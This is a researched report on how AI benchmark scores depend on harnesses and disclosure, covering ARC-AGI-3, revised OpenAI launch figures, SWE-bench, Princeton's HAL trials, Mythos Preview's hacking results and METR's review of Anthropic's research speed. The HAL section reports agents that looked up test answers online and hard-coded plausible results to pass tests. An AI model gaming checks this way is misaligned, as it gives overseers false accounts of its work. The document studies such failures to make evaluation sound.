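A drawback of the adapter is that every company can supply different features, so a higher score may reflect better memory management more than a better model. ARC Prize cannot inspect the preserved reasoning to find out. The more a harness does, the larger this problem becomes. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a harness that saves the history in a log for the model to consult, and reports a score of 99.95%. The technology outlet TNW reports, in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, that Claude Opus 5, a model from July, finished every level with a harness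 that Nvidia built, although it had scored only 30.2% in ARC Prize's test. Nvidia probably used different games, since outsiders have access only to the public ones.

The adapter score better shows what Astra can do for a customer who follows OpenAI's advice, but the Standard score is better for comparing Astra with models that ARC Prize has tested only with the Standard harness. ARC Prize reached a similar view, and its testing policy says the harnesses are for "different evaluation questions". ARC Prize now reports both scores and promises to label each one.

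### How the wrong comparison spread

OpenAI's launch page listed ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in one row of a table. According to a footnote, Astra's score came from OpenAI's harness, which changed two settings. Sol's and Opus 5's scores came from the Standard harness, so the row compared models under different conditions.

TNW's launch article, *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*, repeated the 99.9% and 7.8% figures without mentioning the harness and reported that Astra had reached human parity. Parity is a fair description of the adapter runs, because at max effort Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize did not report the same for the Standard harness. TNW later corrected the comparison and admitted that its coverage had left out the caveat.

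Readers could have learned about both harnesses on launch day. ARC Prize had published its full table, and *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score. The software developer Simon Willison gave both scores with their costs.

Under the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still an eightfold improvement. No equivalent comparison is available for the adapter; the closest figure for Sol is OpenAI's own 38.3%, from the public games. ARC Prize's test confirmed the 99.9%, but only with one harness, and 62.7% was still a record at the time.

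Some people at OpenAI took the launch to mean that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". ARC Prize called Astra a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

### The figures that OpenAI changed after launch

OpenAI published the launch page shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it and put it back later that afternoon with different numbers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies. By 5 September, OpenAI had restored several of the original values:

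| Test and model | First version | Changed to | 5 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol (lower is better) | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| Recent-vulnerability ExploitBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
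| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| HealthBench Professional, Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The ARC-AGI-3 figure had changed even earlier. In a draft sent to journalists before the launch, OpenAI gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which matches ARC Prize's result at max effort. The published 99.9% matches the result at high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the highest score, since it states on its page that scores are the maximum at any effort.

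OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few points with the model version, the harness and the run. It said it had made corrections to give its "best estimate of available model performance", and attributed the 11.5% for Sol to a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. It would not say why it had withdrawn the page, except that the reason was unrelated to the scores.

Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy suspected "benchmaxxing", re-running tests under different conditions to get the highest score. They also criticised OpenAI's technical documentation for giving almost no information about the hallucination test, not even the number of questions. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, which works on evaluation, was less suspicious. Chen said settings often change in the last days before a launch, and wanted companies to explain what changed whenever they revise a score.

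Four of the eight changes in the table improved Astra's position and four improved a competing or older model's, which doesn't support TNW's judgment that the changes mostly favored Astra. The largest change in Astra's favor was the drop in Fable 5.1's mathematics score, which temporarily doubled Astra's lead from about 10 points to 20. That test has 41 problems, so the drop amounts to four problems, and two honest runs could differ by that much. An outsider can't make this rough check on the hallucination rate without knowing the number of questions.

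### Results up to November 2026

Other models have since reached similar scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists November scores of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. These appear in the same column as Opus 5's 30.2% and Sol's 7.8%, so readers can easily repeat the mistake made in September.

The list omits the harness used for each score. Its 99.95% for GPT-6 Astra is the Provider Adapter result, so the column appears to show each model's best score. The November scores probably come from the adapter too.

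| Model | Date | Score | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | Standard |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 97.7% | Not named, probably Provider Adapter |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November 2026 | 99.1% | Not named, probably Provider Adapter |
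| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 100% | Not named, probably Provider Adapter |

Whichever harness produced them, the three November scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the models.

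## Coding agents: one model, many scores

A coding agent is a language model that works on software through a harness, which lets it read files, edit them and run commands. Two harness settings accounted for the difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3. Coding harnesses differ in many more ways, and researchers who have run the same model under several of them report score differences ranging from almost zero to 48 points.

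### One trial on SWE-bench

SWE-bench, released in 2023, consists of bugs that programmers had already reported and fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the original bug report and the project's code from before the fix, but never sees the tests that will grade its work. It must pass all of them, both those that fail until the bug is fixed and those that check that nothing else has broken. Some of the problems turned out to be unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

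In one of the 500, a login function in the web framework Django queries the database even when nobody has entered a username. A person fixed this with a two-line check that ends the function early. An agent's attempt at this problem starts when the harness assembles the context, which is all the text the model will see and consists of standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the bug report. According to *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026), the instructions in Claude Code 2.1.309 take up 4,100 tokens and its 18 tool descriptions another 8,700. The simplest harness in that study has no instructions and a single tool, which runs shell commands and has a 240-token description.

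The model replies with a tool call, such as a search for the login function. The harness runs the search in an isolated copy of the project and adds the output to the context, and the model replies again. Harnesses differ in how they handle commands that fail or hang, and in whether they shorten older text as the trial gets long. The trial ends when the model marks the job finished or reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. The grader then applies the model's code change and runs the hidden tests.

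A harness can also set up a task incorrectly. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) ran the model Kimi K3 in five harnesses, several of which started SWE-bench Verified tasks in the wrong Python environment. The model hit import errors and kept retrying.

### How far the harness moves a score

The largest reported differences come from comparing results on public leaderboards. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects several, including two from Princeton University's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) for which it gives both scores. SWE-bench Pro is a newer test with longer tasks, and SWE-bench Verified Mini is a 50-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. The figures for the full Verified test are from Epoch AI.

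| Model | Test | Lower score | Higher score | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 45.9% (SEAL) | 55.4% (Claude Code) | 9.5 |
| GPT-5 | SWE-bench Verified | – | – | up to 11 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | SWE-bench Verified | – | – | up to 15 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 12% (HAL Generalist) | 46% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 34% (HAL Generalist) | 68% (SWE-Agent) | 34 |
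| o4-mini | SWE-bench Verified Mini | – | – | nearly 48 |

Zhang and colleagues observe that papers commonly present a gain of 2 to 4 points as a meaningful advance. The six leading models scored within 4.9 points of each other under SEAL, a standard harness for SWE-bench Pro. Opus 4.5 gained about twice that much by moving to Claude Code.

Leaderboard entries can differ in other ways, so Zhang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models on 100 SWE-bench Verified problems, twice under each of three harnesses. Replacing a minimal harness with one that had retries, self-checks and error recovery raised GLM-5.1's score from 52.5% to 65.5%. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 each gained 8.5 points. With the harness unchanged, switching models moved the score by at most 5 points. But the researchers had picked models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and harnesses with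 very different designs, which makes the harness look more important than the model. They don't claim that the ratio between the two effects holds generally.

Two studies from October 2026 found much smaller effects. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) compared swapping the harness with rerunning the same model in the same harness. On its set of hard tasks, each changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks. If 13% of outcomes flip by chance, a score on 100 tasks would typically move by 3 or 4 points. The order of the three models in Zhang and colleagues' experiment changed with the harness, but the gaps between them were 0.5 to 5 points, so much of the reordering could be noise.

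*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models under three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task accounted for 32% of the variance in whether a trial succeeded, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. Even small shares matter because a single pass or fail is so variable. If agents solve about half the tasks, 2.7% corresponds to a typical spread of about 8 points between models, and 0.3% to nearly 3 points between harnesses. The harness had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under one harness and 2.6 million under another.

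Stronger models may depend less on their harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, lists SWE-bench Verified scores under mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple public harness, and under the developers' own harnesses. Scores were higher under the developer's harness by 10.9 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Pro. The survey warns that its sources don't always use the same settings. For recent models in well-built harnesses, the choice of harness probably changes the score by a few points, which is still as large as many announced gains.

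A harness can also do work that the score credits to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examined a data-collection test on which Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness handled retries, removed duplicates and submitted the results, and the grader checked the form of the answer but not whether the data was correct. When the researchers left those decisions to the models and graded the data itself, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two older open models.

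### Princeton's 21,730 trials

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes HAL, an attempt to test agents from many developers under common conditions. It reports 21,730 trials of nine models on nine tests of coding, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000. Previously, four or more of these models had been run under the same harness on only two of the nine tests. HAL therefore re-ran public tests but seldom repeated exactly the evaluation a company had announced.

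The team spread the work over hundreds of rented virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. It skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing test, because the run would have cost about $20,000. More reasoning effort did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Kapoor and colleagues published the logs of all the trials and used a language model to search part of them for odd behavior. In eight cases, agents on a web-research test had found the answer online, in the test's own dataset or in a paper. Other agents had written plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. On three of the benchmarks, about 40% of failed tasks involved an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file, so a failure is often weak evidence about the model's ability. The logs also showed that a harness from the official code of TAU-bench, a customer-service test,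 included real test questions among its worked examples, and the team had to discard the runs that used it after paying for them.

An outsider later used the same logs to find errors in HAL itself. In TAU-bench Airline, an agent changes flight bookings for a simulated customer. On the 41 tasks that involve the database, HAL's general-purpose harness scored 13 points lower across nine models than a harness built for the test. Liu (2026) found in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* that the grader ran only when a conversation formally ended, and that the general-purpose harness often sent a closing message and quit before then. Only 51% of its trials reached the grader, compared with 98% for the other harness, and HAL recorded the ungraded trials as failures.

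Liu replayed the logged actions and graded them by the test's own rule, without calling any model. The general-purpose harness's score rose from 30% to 43%, which closed the gap. Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent passes by leaving the database unchanged, even if it does nothing. On tasks that require a change to the database, the score rose only from 28% to 33%. Liu didn't re-grade the SWE-bench runs behind HAL's 34-point differences, so it is unclear whether they contain a similar fault.

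The logs also listed the grader's actions among the agent's in 68% of the airline records. HAL counted the cost of some model calls twice, which inflated the total by 36.5% for the 133 runs that Liu could check. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts HAL's total reported cost at about $46,000, once HAL had grown to 242 runs. If that figure was inflated by the same percentage, the true cost would be closer to $34,000. The Princeton team confirmed Liu's three findings within five weeks and posted warnings, but did not change the published numbers.

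Princeton's SAgE team declared CORE-Bench Hard solved after switching harnesses and correcting grading errors by hand. In this test, agents try to reproduce the results of published research. No model had scored above 51.1% with the harness built for the test. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% in Claude Code, and 95.5% after the corrections, according to the team's website, *HAL*.

HAL no longer adds new models, and its code repository has been archived since July 2026. The team now studies reliability, and for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models through HAL's software. Other researchers use Harbor, a newer shared framework for running agents. *Switch-SWE* (2026), a study of agents that juggle several unfinished tasks, ran all its trials through Harbor and kept each harness at the same version throughout.

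### Why more tasks may not settle a ranking

HAL's data also allow a more general question: would a leaderboard's ranking of models survive a change of tasks and harnesses? Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, separated the variation in HAL's results into several parts. Lasting differences between models have variance $\sigma_M^2$. Some models do unusually well on particular tasks ($\sigma_{IM}^2$) or in particular harnesses ($\sigma_{MA}^2$), and the remainder is $\sigma_e^2$. With $n_i$ tasks and $n_a$ harnesses, the reliability of the ranking is

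$$R = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \frac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

A value of 1 would mean that the ranking reflects only lasting differences between models. A harness that helps every model equally doesn't enter the formula, because it leaves their order unchanged.

Adding tasks shrinks the terms that contain $n_i$, but $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ stays the same. Suppose the variance from models suiting particular harnesses is as large as the variance between models, and the evaluator uses two harnesses. Reliability then can't exceed $1/(1 + 1/2)$, or 0.67, even with infinitely many tasks. In HAL's data, unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of the model ranking by less than 0.10 on every test. On Online Mind2Web, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

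The same leaderboards rank complete products well, where a product is a fixed pair of model and harness. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for these pairs, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the underlying models. The rankings are therefore a better guide to which coding product to choose than to which company has the better model.

Hardy and colleagues recommend adding harnesses, or spreading the tasks over more tests if the aim is to rank models on agent work in general. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine tests instead of one raised the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75. The resulting ranking also agreed better with four outside tests than a simple average of HAL scores did, although three of those comparisons involved only six or seven models.

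The harness estimates are imprecise because most of the HAL tests used only two harnesses. For Online Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between two harnesses' rankings was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58. The method also can't distinguish the effect of a harness that suits certain models from the effect of a grader that skips some of those models' trials, as the grader did on the airline test.

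### Why OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and urged other developers to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the test explained the small gain, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs.

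They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need. For example, the task in one problem is to make a tool read Python's type hints, but the tests import a function called get_annotation. The description never mentions that name, so an agent that chooses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out, and the remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

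These percentages cover only problems that were difficult for a strong model. Such problems are more likely to be faulty, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to the whole test. Still, 59.4% of the 138 problems is 82, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, no model could legitimately score much above 84%.

Some models solved SWE-bench problems that they shouldn't have been able to solve. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests require a parameter that the description doesn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it had learned about the parameter from a later version of Django. SWE-bench takes its problems from public code, which AI developers also use to train their models.

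OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, for up to 15 turns each. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI separately checked whether its questions had revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some original repairs or problem descriptions, and Gemini did so for one problem when given only its identification number. OpenAI published examples but no count of affected problems, so outsiders can't correct old scores for memorisation.

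OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same questioning found fewer and milder cases of memorisation there, and no model could reproduce a complete repair from memory.

### What a developer must disclose for a re-run

Zhang and colleagues propose that every published agent score come with a "Harness Card", a structured description of the harness. Liu proposes further checks on grading and record-keeping. Together with the problems that evaluators have run into, their proposals suggest that a developer should disclose:

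- The exact model version, the reasoning effort and the type of API. In Ye, Liu and colleagues' *Claw-Eval* (2026), a larger reasoning budget raised the share of tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved three times out of three by 23.6 points, but GPT-5.4's by at most 3.7. The company MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on TAU-bench between its own API and a standard one, according to Epoch AI.
- The harness's name and version, its instructions, and its tools with their descriptions and error messages.
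- The size of the context, the rules for shortening it, and anything the agent remembers from earlier trials.
- The rules for retries and self-checks, the limits on steps, time and tokens, and any point at which a person must approve an action.
- The computing environment, including software versions and internet access. In the *SWE-Bench Pro V2* experiment, two harnesses used a different copy of the program Node from the grader's, which spoiled 13 trials.
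- The version of the test and any tasks left out. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 Verified problems for o3 and o4-mini. Counting the other 23 as failures would turn a score of 70% into about 67%.
- The version of the grader, and the share of trials that reached it.
- The number of trials per task, including failed and abandoned ones, with logs that identify whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader took each action.

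For an open model, the list should also name the hosting company, since faults there can lower a score.

Companies may object that a product harness is a trade secret. It is part of what they sell, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that competition gives companies strong reasons to make their harnesses different. Liu notes that new versions also appear within weeks, so a detailed description could be out of date before an outsider finishes the re-run.

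Secrecy is a weaker objection to letting outsiders re-run a test than to fully explaining the score, because an outsider can run a harness without reading its source code. A developer could publish the version number of the harness it tested and keep that version available for download. But if part of the product runs on the company's servers, an update there can still change the result.

A company that won't release its harness can still publish a second score using a public harness. Epoch AI considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually good enough for comparing models, but says that measuring the best achievable performance requires leading products such as Claude Code. Outsiders could check the model's score on the public harness, but they would have to take the company's word for the higher score from its own product. Even if a company disclosed its harness, it could still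 try many harnesses and publish only the best result, unless it also had to report the others.

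## Anthropic's restricted model and internal data: what outsiders could check

Anyone with API access and enough money can try to re-run a coding test, even if the developer has left out some of the settings. In 2026 Anthropic made two claims that no outsider could reproduce alone. It announced a large improvement in the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that only selected organisations could use. It also said how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but most of the evidence was in the company's internal records.

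### Mythos Preview and the people who could test it

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank. Anthropic wrote that the model "demonstrates a leap" in two skills an attacker needs: finding flaws in software and exploiting them, which means using a known flaw to make the software do something its owner never allowed.

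Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, with up to $100 million in API credits, so that they could secure their own software. Everyone else had to rely on Anthropic's account. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a critic who objected that "you can't evaluate it yourself". The critic accepted that some of the results were probably real, but wanted to know under what conditions the model had found the flaws and how much people had helped.

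The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) did get access. It reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model was a step up from earlier ones, with the larger improvement on simulated attacks that take many steps. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it in any of its ten. Because ten attempts is a small sample, the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate is wide, from about 11% to 60%.

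Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that AISI could not determine whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems. AISI's tests therefore supported the claim of a jump in capability, but not the most alarming interpretation of it.

### Epoch AI's split verdict

By June several sources had published scores, but people disagreed about what they meant. Some people pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already on sale, matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) collected the public evidence and treated the two skills separately.

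Epoch AI gathered results from about fifteen tests of how well models exploit flaws. It took some scores from public leaderboards and developers' own documents, and read others off charts published by AISI and by XBOW, a security company with access to the model. Epoch AI re-analyzed these published scores rather than raw records, and did not run the model itself. One score, 100% on a test Anthropic had built, came from a remark that the model had exploited every flaw tested.

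Epoch AI then combined the scores into a single index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead, so at the trend's pace a model this good would have arrived around November. It was almost certainly ahead of the trend, but the size of its lead is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval from 1 to 5.

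Some of the tests included software flaws that no model could exploit in the way required. ExploitGym, which has 898 real flaws, estimated that only 60 to 70% of them could be fully exploited under its conditions. Epoch AI treated 65% as a perfect score, much as it did with the faulty problems in FrontierMath, and found that any cap of 50% or more gave similar results.

The review also explained why earlier comparisons had disagreed. Some testers had measured an early snapshot of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Glasswing partners received in April. Several of the tests were also so easy for both models that they could not show the difference that newer, harder tests did.

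Epoch AI could not reach an equally clear answer on finding flaws, because every public test of that skill was already too easy. It instead looked at how many serious flaws 21 notable organisations had recorded. The number was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

The rise coincided with both the release of Mythos Preview and a surge in spending. An organisation that receives free credits and searches its code far more thoroughly will find more flaws, even with an older model. Reports from the partners have the same weakness. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, rated Mythos Preview as highly as elite security researchers, but Epoch AI warned against treating companies that had received free credits as neutral.

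Other evidence suggested that older models were already good at finding software flaws. The startup AISLE said that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program, which weakens this evidence. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools, but several AI tools had already searched curl, so there may have been little left to find.

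A direct test would be to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, and count the real flaws each found. A Glasswing partner could have run it. The closest to this is a private Anthropic test in which a model has to find a flaw and use it at least to crash the program. Mythos Preview succeeded 76.7% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 61.5%. The gap is sizeable, but the test combines finding flaws with exploiting them, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat it.

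Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploiting flaws, and that its advantage in finding them was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious. Outsiders confirmed half of what Anthropic had announced and could neither confirm nor refute the rest.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, to evaluate its claim about research speed. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR relies on donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and free use of them.

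METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people and fifteen interviews. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future model, and figures on Anthropic's computing power, headcount and staff use of AI. It also saw measurements from pretraining, when a model learns to predict text, and from reinforcement learning, when it later learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks.

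METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The calculation that readers can follow uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many test scores into one scale. METR compared the slope of the scores before and after October 2025:

$$\text{acceleration} = \frac{\text{points gained per year since October 2025}}{\text{points gained per year before}}$$

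The result was 1.9. On METR's chart the recent slope is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one must have been about 15. The answer depends a good deal on which models and which method the analyst chooses:

| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same data under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
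| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or other companies may tune their models to the tests more than Anthropic does.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, and stressed how uncertain that was. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. METR's staff arrived at the 80% by weighing the internal evidence, not by using a formula, which makes it the hardest of these numbers for anyone else to check.

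### What Anthropic removed and what readers can still test

Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's text. METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it had been free to share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted the confidential details because they could help rival developers move faster.

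METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. Mowshowitz took METR to be hinting that the private evidence made a stronger case than the public evidence, but readers can't confirm that. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to put it together.

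Readers soon began to work with the AECI chart. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw it with different trend lines. The points also fit a sudden jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones, which led dprkay to suspect that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the chart contains fewer independent data points than it seems to. None of this contradicts METR's range, but it shows how much the headline number depends on where the analyst chooses to bend the trend line.

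In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist accepted the acceleration but questioned its cause, pointing out that the bend in late 2025 is visible in Epoch AI's ordinary index, without any internal models. OpenAI's models show a similar bend in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering, and coding agents were too weak then to have caused it. Perhaps Anthropic got the same benefit from such models a year later.

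METR partly agrees, since it thought factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The scores can't show how much those factors contributed, because the line would be steeper under either explanation. Records of what Anthropic changed in its training would help, and METR saw such data.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, used Anthropic's public report of an eightfold rise in code output to estimate how much research had sped up. If non-coding work took half of everyone's time and had not sped up, even instant coding could only have doubled output. Kwa inferred that research as a whole had probably sped up by more than a factor of two. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions. For example, the additional code may be less useful than the code people wrote before.

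METR can also test models that anyone can buy, as it did for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Other evaluators could repeat that kind of work without Anthropic's permission, but it excludes the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that adding those raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

### The August risk report

METR's access mattered most for a sentence that Anthropic had already published. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR could read the private version, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and thought that figure more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of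 2 overall."

METR used numbers from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a research speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was literally consistent with the private estimate, but it understated the acceleration because it presented as a clear limit a level that Anthropic privately thought it might already have passed. Outsiders with only the public text could not have noticed this.

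The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for acceleration. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on its observations of current models.

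METR had also criticised Anthropic's previous risk report, from February. In May, METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report rested substantially on internal tests, monitoring and the survey, which Anthropic only summarised. Readers therefore could not see all the evidence, even though the report contained no redactions for METR to comment on.

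### OpenAI's published loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI published a set of internal measurements that outsiders could analyze for themselves. It gave the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text that it hasn't seen. If the text has $N$ tokens and the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p_i$ each time, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

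A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. OpenAI measured every model on the same text, which came from its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) plotted models' pretraining losses by release date for METR and fitted two straight lines. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's unreleased internal model out of the fit. Readers can test the result by changing the date where the trend breaks, dropping a model or fitting a curve instead.

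The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offered another explanation for the bend in METR's chart. gw argued that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then released the improvements all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming together, and that date is close to the bend. On this account, OpenAI was catching up through ordinary human research, and the steep line need not continue. gw called this the "null hypothesis to beat" and faulted METR for leaving it out.

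The loss figures also need careful interpretation, because general capability indexes show no matching break. On 5 December METR suggested that models differ in how well they use extra output, so a better base model doesn't always score higher after long reasoning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) points out that this is a hypothesis from a research note, which METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

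Outsiders can recalculate the slope from the 13 published numbers, but they have to trust the numbers themselves. They can't measure the loss because OpenAI has not released most of the base models or the code it used as test text. They can check everything METR did with the numbers, but only a small part of the Anthropic assessment.

### Misuse, competitors and the cost of secrecy

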